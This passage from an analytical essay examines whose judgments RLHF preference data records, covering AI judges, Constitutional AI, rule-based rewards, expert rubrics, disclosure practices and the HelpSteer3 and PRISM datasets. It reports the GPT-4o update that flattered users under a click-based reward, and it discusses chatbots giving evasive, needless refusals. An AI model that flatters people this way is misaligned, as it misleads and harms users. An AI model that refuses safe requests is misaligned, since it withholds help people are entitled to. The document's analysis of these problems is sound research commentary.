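The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. In a simulation with panels of five, panels from the more consistent half reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Almost any way of halving the pool would reverse some close verdicts, so the natural comparison would be with halves chosen at random.

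The measure of inconsistency behind both results also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who sees a great difference between a worried parent's question and a request for a method will give widely varying ratings within that theme, and will count as inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

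Their examples of people contradicting themselves on identical material are more convincing, and they are a problem for both sides of the argument about raters. If T changes from Monday to Thursday, a developer that gave its raters complete freedom, good pay and no gold questions would still not obtain stable human preferences, because better working conditions cannot give people a settled view about "Hello". Where people have no firm opinion, clear instructions may also displace very little of what they think.

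Consistency is also a limited test of whether a rater is expressing her own preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording of the question, predicts what the person does, and fits her related attitudes. A rater who carefully applies a rulebook will show the first two, because the rulebook stays the same. Testing the third could reveal that she wants something different for herself, but that requires a record of what she chooses as a user.

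Repeating items is cheap enough to do routinely. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, which adds $250 to a $5,000 job in their example. In a crossed test, the repeats would work best in the condition without instructions, because a rater who contradicts herself there cannot be misreading a rule. The researchers would then know how stable people's tastes are before estimating how much those tastes affect ratings.

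## Replacing raters with written rules, AI judges and experts

Since 2022, developers have given part of the raters' work to language models, mostly to save time and money. Comparing the models' choices with the raters' also helps show what the raters contributed. Suppose an AI judge, a language model asked which of two answers is better, is given the developer's instructions but no other information about the project. If its choices match the raters' labels, the labels contained little beyond those instructions and common knowledge. Where its choices differ, the raters may have added something of their own.

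### What counts as a match

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so an AI judge that agreed with a typical rater that often would be as good a substitute for that rater as another rater would be.

An average like this can still hide a large difference. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. On 80 ordinary pairs, 85% of raters favour the same answer, and the judge always picks it. On the 20 contested pairs, 70% of raters favour one answer, and the judge always picks the other. The judge then agrees with a randomly chosen rater at a rate of

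0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.74

Two raters agree only 71% of the time (0.80 × 0.745 + 0.20 × 0.58). By this measure, the judge is a better substitute than a second rater, but it contradicts the majority on every contested pair.

A more revealing check would be to train a reward model on some raters' labels and see whether it predicts other raters' choices better than the judge does. Random mistakes by the first raters can't give the reward model an advantage, so a clear lead would suggest a pattern in the labels that the judge couldn't get from the instructions. Running the judge without the instructions would also help. If it matched the raters just as well, the instructions probably made little difference on those pairs.

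### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early attempt to replace human raters. Researchers at Anthropic wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They trained it using 16 written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of asking people to label which answers were harmful.

The first stage used a model that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF only to be helpful. In one example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model named an app that would do it. The researchers' program then prompted the model to identify what was harmful about this reply, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite its original reply, the model advised against the hacking. The program ran four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle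 at random each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised replies.

In the second stage, an AI judge replaced the rater. The newly trained chatbot wrote two replies to a prompt, and the judge compared them using one principle drawn at random. One such principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's label was a probability. For example, if the judge gave the letter A a probability of 0.30 as its next word and the letter B a probability of 0.10, the label was 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75% for A. A reward model fitted to that label alone would score A higher than B by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

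The researchers also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered. The judge was then almost certain nearly every time, and the resulting chatbot gave more extreme responses. They therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. However sure the judge was, a single label could then imply a lead of no more than ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the researchers partly chose the strength of the AI's "preference".

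The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF and still relied on raters. Anthropic mixed the 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

Raters found the chatbot trained on AI labels for harmlessness more harmless than one trained on human labels. This is weak evidence that the AI labels were better, because Anthropic changed its instructions to raters after collecting the human labels. It had first asked raters simply to choose the more harmless reply, and they had rewarded evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, it told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Raters therefore judged the chatbot trained on human labels by a different standard from the one it had learned.

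Raters who favored evasive replies in this experiment had arguably done what they were asked, since Bai and colleagues themselves call such replies "completely harmless". Their choices therefore don't show that they liked evasion. Bai and colleagues add that the evasiveness may also have come from an earlier procedure in which workers picked the more harmful reply at each step. A substitution test can isolate the raters' own contribution only if the judge and the raters work from the same written instructions.

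The researchers also wrote and answered 438 comparisons themselves, then used them to test AI judges. The largest models came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they could reason before answering. Both were scored against the researchers' own answers, so the test measured how well each agreed with the researchers' judgment.

### What an AI judge draws on

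Coyne reads constitutional AI as a mixture of two of his roles. The developer extends its own judgment by choosing the principles. The model's judgments about whether a principle applies are a kind of evidence, drawn from its pretraining data, about what the words mean and how people use them. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both.

He also holds that the principles are specific enough to convey some of the developer's preferences, unlike the bare "avoid harmfulness" that raters often receive. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue nearly the opposite, objecting that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harm is. Anthropic's 2022 principles seem to support this objection. Telling a judge to imagine a wise and friendly person conveys little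 about Anthropic, and the judge has to get its idea of wisdom from somewhere else. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles in the first stage did not noticeably change how harmless the revised replies were, which would make sense if the revisions depended mostly on the model's existing idea of harm.

An AI judge's estimate of what "most people" would find offensive draws on its pretraining data. That data over-represents people who write a great deal online, and nobody chose them as a sample of the community, so the estimate may differ from what a survey of the public would find.

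Most AI judges have also learned from raters. Anthropic's main experiments were a fairly clean test because they used a judge with only pretraining, but the judge that reasoned in writing was a chatbot trained on raters' helpfulness labels. If such a judge agrees with raters, the agreement may come from its training on earlier raters' labels. Even a judge with only pretraining is less independent today, because the web now contains a lot of text from chatbots that raters helped train.

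A mismatch between an AI judge and raters is usually more informative than a match. A judge that has learned from raters should imitate them more easily, so any consistent difference is more likely to be real. The judge may still have misread the instructions, so someone would need to examine the pairs on which they disagree.

A judge's agreement with raters on stored pairs may also not carry over to new ones. Razeghi points out that we can't tell from a fixed set of candidate answers how a model will behave when it writes its own, for example how often it will ask a clarifying question. He bounds the resulting error by the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, if a judge and the raters disagree on 10% of stored pairs, and the distance between those pairs and the ones that arise later in training is 0.3,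 the judge and raters could disagree on up to 40% of the later pairs.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted to move safety labelling at OpenAI from people to written rules because human labels cost a lot and go out of date when the company changes its policy. Instructions are also hard to convey to raters. For requests about self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers audited a sample of labels every week for gaps in the instructions. Correcting a gap could mean discarding labels or collecting new ones, whereas a corrected rule takes effect immediately.

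On this account, anything raters add of their own is a fault to remove. That is reasonable for the hotline, where the raters had overlooked a fact about the users, but would be less so if a rater had noticed something the policy's writers missed.

The researchers divided the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The chatbot then learns to maximise

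R(answer) = r(answer) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the score from a reward model trained on raters' helpfulness comparisons. A program sets the weights w so that, on examples written by a model, the total ranks answers in the order the policy requires. The only human labels in the safety part covered 518 answers, and the researchers made those labels themselves in order to tune the wording of the questions. The AI judge had to be a large one. A model of about GPT-4's size classified the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

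The researchers compared three chatbots. To collect human safety labels for one of them, they used experienced raters who already knew the policy.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With raters' safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

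The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns and treats them as equally important, so the finding that rules beat raters depends on a value judgment by the developer. A developer that considered one disallowed reply as bad as five needless refusals might rank the chatbots differently. With errors weighted that way, the chatbot trained on raters' safety labels scores 15.3 and the one trained on rules scores 16.6 (5 × 2.73 + 2.99), where lower is better.

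The refusals don't show that the raters were timid, either. The first chatbot trained on their labels refused every safe request in the test, which Mu and colleagues traced to the mix of examples. They had asked raters to collect varied answers for each request but hadn't said how many should be bad refusals, and only a third of the safe requests had one. The reward model was therefore trained on far more good refusals than bad ones. They replaced some answers by hand with refusals from a list of about 50, and used the corrected data for the comparison in the table.

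The paper also comes close to directly testing whether an automatic system can replace raters. Raters and the system each sorted the same 5,871 requests into those the chatbot should answer, refuse or gently decline. Raters agreed with the system on 85% of the requests it marked to answer, 90% of those it marked to refuse and 96% of those it marked to gently decline, or about 88% overall. They marked slightly fewer requests as safe to answer than the system did (2,679 against 2,855). On this task, the raters' labels apparently contained little beyond the policy and common knowledge, although we can't tell how much of the remaining 12% reflected raters' own judgment without knowing how often two raters would have agreed.

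Sorting requests by policy is probably one of the easiest cases for replacing raters. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggest leaving qualities like coherence to human labels. In these experiments, Anthropic and OpenAI replaced raters where they already knew what answer they wanted, and both kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

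### Comparisons with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels for three text tasks, and people liked the results about equally. The method worked even when the AI judge was no larger than the model being trained. This early result made AI feedback look like a general replacement for human raters, but it doesn't show that the labels matched. Raters and an AI judge could disagree about many pairs and still both produce labels that train a model to write clear, relevant summaries.

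In a later study of discretion, Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on labels from Anthropic's raters went against agreed principles more often than two general-purpose models did. The labels therefore contained a pattern that the general-purpose models did not reproduce, though it may have come partly from Anthropic's instructions.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) tested a way to choose which pairs to send to people and which to an AI judge. Reward models trained on the mixture did better on a standard test than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. This fits the view that raters contribute most when a case is neither obvious nor covered by a firm rule.

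Developers evidently still find people useful. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. OpenAI's contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. The summary is a useful addition to the older design because it can show whether a contractor gave an unusual rating after reading the request differently or judging the replies differently.

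Raters still judge replies by the instructions they are given. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves raters to decide how much warmth is appropriate. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like and to be less sycophantic, so a contractor is supposed to mark down a flattering reply even if they enjoy it.

### Experts who write the rules

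Some developers now pay professionals to write the criteria as well as judge by them. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, but the journalist Josh Dzieza writes, in a feature excerpted by beSpacific, that no objective test shows whether financial analysis or advertising copy is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a jobs platform for engineers, is one of the main suppliers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), it places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's co-founder discusses why AI labs need such rubrics more than raw text.

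A rubric can serve as a reward much as OpenAI's rules do. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and assigns points to each item. An AI judge checks an answer against the list, and the chatbot learns to write answers that earn more points. The expert may never compare two of the chatbot's answers.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how this works in medicine. It is a test of finished models, but developers can use the same kind of scoring in training. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

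Suppose two doctors write rubrics for the headache question. They agree about the medicine and use the same four criteria, but assign different point values to each criterion.

| Criterion | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Blunt answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor the same day | +9 | +4 | No | Yes |
| Mentions tension headache as a common cause | +5 | +5 | Yes | Yes |
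| Is short enough to read at a glance | +3 | +8 | Yes | No |
| Sounds certain about one diagnosis | −6 | −2 | Yes | No |

Under the first doctor's rubric, the blunt answer scores 2 points out of 17 (12%) and the cautious one 14 (82%). Under the second doctor's, the blunt answer scores 11 (65%) and the cautious one 9 (53%). The first criterion depends on medical knowledge that a developer may lack. But the points also depend on each doctor's view of how to weigh reassurance against a small risk, and a medical degree doesn't give a doctor special authority to decide that for everyone.

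In HealthBench, OpenAI also tested whether a model could replace physicians as graders. It compared GPT-4.1's decisions about whether answers met certain shared criteria with physicians' decisions. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did. GPT-4.1 had learned partly from human feedback, but the result suggests that applying a clear medical criterion depends little on the individual physician. The physicians contributed mostly by deciding what to look for and how much it should count.

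### Evidence or the client's standard

Coyne thinks raters should supply evidence on factual questions because developers usually know no more about them than raters do. Experts often know much more than either. A lawyer who knows that Ohio landlords have 30 days to return a deposit can tell a developer that its chatbot is wrong, and the developer has reason to believe her regardless of its policy.

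The same lawyer applies the client's standard when she decides whether the chatbot should draft the tenant's letter or send him to a solicitor. If the company's guide requires her to penalise anything that resembles legal advice, her rubric will put that policy in a lawyer's words. A reader who knows only that lawyers wrote the criteria could easily mistake the policy for the profession's view.

A finished rubric doesn't show why a reviewer deleted a lawyer's criterion. Drafts with reviewers' comments would show whether the reviewer deleted it because a statute contradicts it or because the company wants friendlier answers.

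Job titles can also overstate raters' expertise. In November 2026 a Mercor recruiter emailed the science journalist John Horgan about the company's "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning. Horgan (2026) quotes the email in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*. A reference answer can become the standard for judging later answers, so its author has more influence than a rater who compares two replies. But a journalist has less claim to special knowledge about general reasoning than a doctor has about drug doses.

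Pay varies widely. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, and Bianet reports that some specialists are paid more but still work in precarious conditions. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for a typical kind of work open to US residents. Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers, including a screenwriter who called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza writes that decent money depends on luck, speed, the right expertise and satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

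Some experts have no other job to fall back on if a client drops them. Katya, one of Dzieza's subjects, had lost her job, which she blamed on ChatGPT, and was urgently looking for somewhere to live when Mercor invited her to apply. Someone in her position, judged by metrics she couldn't see, would have good reason to write criteria that a reviewer will approve quickly, even if she knows that the best work in her field often doesn't meet them.

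## Naming the data and assigning responsibility

Suppose a chatbot gives the blunt answer about the headache to a user who has meningitis, and the user takes ibuprofen and goes to bed. When a reporter asks why the chatbot answered that way, the developer replies that it learned from human preferences and that people prefer direct answers. This would partly excuse the developer if it had surveyed the public and followed the result. But the developer chose the blunt answer, and the raters applied that choice, if its instructions told raters to put directness first and its vendor dropped those who didn't. A reporter who knows only the phrase "human preferences" will probably assume that something like a survey took place.

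### Misattribution

Coyne uses the word "misattribution" for a mismatch between how a developer publicly describes its rating process and how the process works. A developer that really defers to experts or a representative panel can fairly say that it had good reason not to interfere, and some of the responsibility for the result then passes to the experts or panel. If the developer says this but keeps selecting, correcting and overruling the raters, it still has most of the responsibility, even though it appears to have passed it on.

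Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced in 2019 for using a technology or process to obscure one's responsibility for a decision. Laundering suggests intent, but a developer can also misattribute responsibility by accident. For example, a marketing team may copy the phrase "human preferences" from a research paper without reading the rater instructions in its appendix, and still mislead a reporter.

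Coyne doesn't accuse any particular developer of misattribution. To support such a charge, a critic would need to find a public claim that raters or the public decided something, then show that the process left the decision with the developer.

### What developers disclose

Evidence about the process is now hard to get. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 transparency index, reproduces what Anthropic wrote about data workers in the system card it published with Claude 4. Anthropic says it uses data work platforms to find people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and safe workplaces. Its standard agreement requires crowd-work contractors to meet the minimum expectations in its wellbeing standards, but only to "consider implementing"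 the best practices.

The index team gave Anthropic no point for disclosing its instructions to raters. Anthropic had published some in its earlier research on RLHF, but the team couldn't tell whether raters still used them. Anthropic got no point for labour practices either, because the team found nothing about pay, though it found a good deal about worker protections. Anthropic said further details about its sources of human data were proprietary.

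OpenAI, which submitted its own answers to the index, disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for raters' instructions, pay, location and protections. The only data acquisition item that OpenAI satisfied concerns its web crawler. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

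The item on labour practices isn't especially demanding, because a developer can earn the point by saying that it isn't aware of these practices. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the public can look up a pay rate. Even so, according to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Wan and colleagues report that one company declined because, it said, its team was too busy.

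Anthropic appears to have retained its commitments in later system cards. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written summary of a passage in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, describes welfare standards that Anthropic imposes on platforms by contract. An online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Anthropic*, lists similar promises about pay and workplaces. These promises matter to workers, but they don't help a reader find out whose judgment the workers apply.

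### Papers, terminology and retelling

The research papers are mostly open about whose preferences their data records, and anyone who reads them in full, including the appendices, can see that the public did not make the decisions. OpenAI's researchers counted themselves among the people whose preferences InstructGPT reflects. Anthropic's researchers reported how they chose raters and how poorly those raters agreed with them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) includes the complete guidelines for a dataset that NVIDIA released to the public.

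The technical term carries more risk because few readers outside the field know its narrow meaning. Researchers can easily reduce that risk. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) call their participants' ratings "contextual preferences". They avoid "revealed preferences" because economists attach assumptions to that phrase that the ratings may not meet. They also distinguish the ratings from the "stated preferences" they collected in an earlier survey.

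Preference data is mostly misdescribed in public accounts, where journalists and developers write about "human preferences" for readers who have never seen the instructions or the screening test. In its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI acknowledged its researchers' influence but still called the training signal "human preferences."

Recent system cards, by contrast, use phrases such as "human trainers" and "preference selection", which are so vague about whose judgment the labels contain that they can hardly be false. A developer that publishes only such phrases hasn't misattributed anything, but other people then have to explain where the labels come from, and most of them will say "human preferences". Leaving out the raters' instructions is now a bigger problem than anything false in the papers.

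### The developer's claim to decide

For many datasets, an accurate name would be "the developer's judgments, as applied by paid raters". Coyne gives two reasons why a developer might be entitled to make these judgments. The first is that it has a stake in the product, since a chatbot's answers affect its maker's reputation and may even count as a form of the company's own speech. Similarly, few people think a newspaper wrongs its readers by choosing how formal its articles should be.

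If the developer accepts that the standard for judging answers is its own, it is accountable when the chatbot does harm. If responsibility is spread over thousands of raters, each rater can say she only compared two answers, and the developer can say it only counted the results.

Developers can also cite what happened when OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

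Before OpenAI launched the update, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and began the release. Four days later, it started to withdraw the update.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 1.5. If the chatbot learns to maximise the main score plus w times the click score, the frank answer's lead is

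(1.0 + 0.5w) − (0.4 + 1.5w) = 0.6 − w

The chatbot learns to be frank when w is below 0.6 and to flatter when w is above 0.6. The developer chooses w, although the clicks come from users.

OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It did not shift that responsibility to users, even though they had approved of the model.

The episode is good evidence that immediate approval is a poor guide to what serves people. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. The episode is weaker evidence against giving the public a say, because a thumbs-up is a quick reaction from whoever clicks, and nobody had asked those users how much a chatbot should flatter them. OpenAI also suspects that other changes contributed, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations.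 The company's own judgment was part of the failure, since it added the new reward and then overrode its testers.

### Deciding for everyone else

The main objection to developers' authority is that a few people decide questions on which the public reasonably disagrees. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". Coyne warns that leaving decisions to developers "risks elitism and paternalism".

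A company's stake in its product is a good reason to let it choose its chatbot's tone, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how the chatbot discusses abortion or a disputed election, because those decisions mostly affect other people.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much it matters who decides. They had 1,500 people rate answers from 21 models, then repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American participants. They treated the model each group rated highest on average as that group's choice, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups made up only of men tended to choose models that other participants liked less. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white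 participants less well.

The experiment involved choosing among finished models, while a developer writes rules for a new one. But a developer's staff are also a small, unrepresentative group, so the result gives some reason to worry about them.

A representative panel has a better claim to decide, but it can't guarantee a result that suits everyone. When participants saw up to four models' answers side by side, even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time. Many people will therefore get a chatbot they would not have picked, whoever decides.

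On contested public questions, the objection seems stronger than the property argument. The accountability argument holds up better, but it depends on candour, because a developer can't defend its control by saying that someone must be answerable and then tell the public that the raters decided.

### What a truthful description contains

A description of preference data should let an outsider work out whose judgments the data contains. It should include the instructions, with their dates and rulings on hard cases, and the rule for selecting raters. It should state the cutoff raters had to meet, whose answers they had to match, and what share of labels the developer or vendor later dropped or changed. It should also cover pay and channels for objection, because they affect how freely a rater can depart from the expected answer.

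*Locating Risk* (2025) notes that current documentation standards tend to focus on AI systems, datasets and work platforms without directly addressing risks to workers' wellbeing.

The table applies this list to HelpSteer3-Preference and to PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built.

| | HelpSteer3-Preference | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Public; a fixed order of priorities | Public; no definition of a good answer |
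| Selection | More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, through the vendors Scale AI and Translated; specialists for science, code and languages | 1,500 English speakers recruited through Prolific; British and American samples matched to census data |
| Cutoff | Vendors removed "under-performing" raters; pass mark not stated | No agreement test described |
| Labels overruled | Outlying labels and pairs with wide disagreement; share not stated | No filter for disagreement described |
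| Pay | At least the local minimum wage at Translated; "fair and competitive" at Scale AI; no figures | £9 an hour |
| Objections | Support staff and an anonymous hotline at Scale AI; appeals against bad ratings at Translated | Written comments on every conversation |

### HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and simplicity of language. If two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. They can follow their own taste on how complex the language should be only if the answers are equal on everything else.

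The rater's justification has to open with a set formula, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and she must avoid phrases like "I think that". NVIDIA wanted uniform text, but the second rule also removes the most natural way for her to say that a view is her own.

Raters also have to flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The dataset would therefore include neither the headache question nor the tenant's question about his deposit, and it can't show how anyone would weigh caution against directness in such cases.

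NVIDIA then filtered the labels, keeping the three ratings for each pair that agreed most closely and discarding the others. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The five ratings average zero, which is a tie. NVIDIA would keep −2, −2 and −1 and discard the two ratings that clearly favoured Response 2. The remaining three average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the dataset records Response 1 as better.

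NVIDIA dropped a pair if even its three closest ratings differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues explain that such a pair was probably too subjective, or that some raters had missed something important. Dropping these pairs is sensible if the aim is to find the better answer, but it removes many of the cases where people's preferences differ most.

The filter also inflates measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high, and credit it partly to the filtering. If raters had only two options, at least three of any five would give the same answer, so keeping the three closest answers would produce perfect agreement even if everyone had clicked at random. The effect is smaller on a six-point scale, but filtering still raises agreement.

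The choice of vendor may have affected the labels too. Scale AI's raters mostly showed a clear preference for one answer, while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, "explicitly or implicitly", to give stronger judgments. They add that Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual part, may have had easier prompts, with less difference between the answers.

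A group of raters from 77 countries and regions is diverse, meaning that it includes many kinds of people. Coyne distinguishes this from a representative group, which has roughly the same proportions of each kind as the population. In the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, 57% of the raters were in the United States and 17% in Britain.

These facts support the claim that vetted raters applying NVIDIA's published criteria gave similar verdicts on the same answer. For science and code, where raters needed a relevant degree or work experience, the labels are also fair evidence of which answer is more correct. These facts don't support the claim that people around the world prefer the winning answers.

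### PRISM

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM links each rating to an anonymous profile, so other researchers can see which kinds of people disagreed.

The task took 70 minutes on average and paid about £10.50. Participants had little income at stake and no company standard to match, so they had much less reason than a full-time rater to guess what anyone expected.

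PRISM participants' ratings varied with where they lived. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. A filter like HelpSteer3-Preference's could have removed many of the differences between people that PRISM was designed to record.

PRISM supports the claim that a roughly census-matched sample of British or American online workers, using their own standards, rated these models' answers in a certain way in late 2023. The full dataset includes only English speakers and leans towards white, Western and educated people, so it does not represent humanity as a whole. Not every rating expresses a settled view either. Ghafouri and colleagues showed this with the participant who gave the same greeting three very different scores.

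The ratings also can't show that an answer is true or safe. Participants gave lower scores to refusals, and to answers in which a model pointed out that it was an AI without personal opinions. Those scores are useful evidence of what participants liked, but some of the refusals may have been right. Kirk and colleagues warn that people can want things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that seem human.

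PRISM's participants had no authority in Coyne's sense either, because no developer had agreed to follow their ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of what they offered, writing that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

### Remedies

Publishing the instructions, with dates and anonymised rulings on hard cases, is the easiest remedy and should come first. Anthropic withholds details because competitors could use them. NVIDIA published its guidelines anyway. It used Scale AI, which has also supplied OpenAI, so working with a large vendor evidently doesn't prevent publication. A company whose main business is a chatbot may have more to lose. It may also worry about employment claims, since detailed instructions are evidence that it controls the raters' work. Neither concern is a reason for the public to accept "human preferences" as a description of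 data collected under instructions it can't read.

A developer could also ask raters, after they mark the answer that best fits the guidelines, to mark the one they would rather receive. This would take little extra time because they have already read both. Asking on 5% of HelpSteer3-Preference's pairs would give about 2,000 answers. If raters' own choices differed from their official labels on 20% of those pairs, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The developer could then report how often its raters chose against their own preferences.

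This is less informative than the crossed test, because the same people give both answers and the guidelines may already have changed their taste. A rater who fears for her job may also repeat the official answer. Developers could reduce both problems by asking new raters before they see any guidelines and by keeping individual answers from the vendor.

Representative panels suit contested questions better, and they needn't cost much. At PRISM's rate, 300 people would earn about £3,150 in total, compared with the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller labelling contract. Persuading a developer to accept a result it dislikes is harder than paying for the panel.

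A panel may be more useful for writing rules than for comparing answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public helped choose the principles and a model applied them. Coyne points out that the model extends the public's judgment instead of the developer's. Paid raters could also apply a panel's rules, with ordinary agreement checks. The developer could then truthfully say that the standard came from the public, as long as it disclosed any later changes to the rules.

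Panels can still treat minorities badly. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a process that ignores a minority's preferences when it should consider them. The non-white participants in the American experiment lost out in this way while the average improved. A panel therefore needs a rule for protecting minorities before it sees any results. Kirk and colleagues add that people who deliberate in a group may reach different conclusions from people who answer alone, so a survey can't fully replace discussion.

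Raters could also have a say in the rules. The channels Wang and colleagues describe cover pay, bad reviews, discipline and general concerns, but none is specifically for challenging a guideline. Raters see thousands of cases and are often the first to notice when a rule gives absurd results. A developer could let them contest a rule without risk to their accounts, answer each objection in writing, and publish how many objections led to a change.

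Raters' experience gives them a strong claim to be heard on how a rule works in practice, but it doesn't entitle them to decide what a chatbot should tell the public about abortion. Users chose neither the raters nor the developer's staff.

Kirk and colleagues also object that participation "remains thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work seldom share in the profits. More accurate names for the data would not fix this, since a developer could describe its raters' work honestly and still pay them too little.
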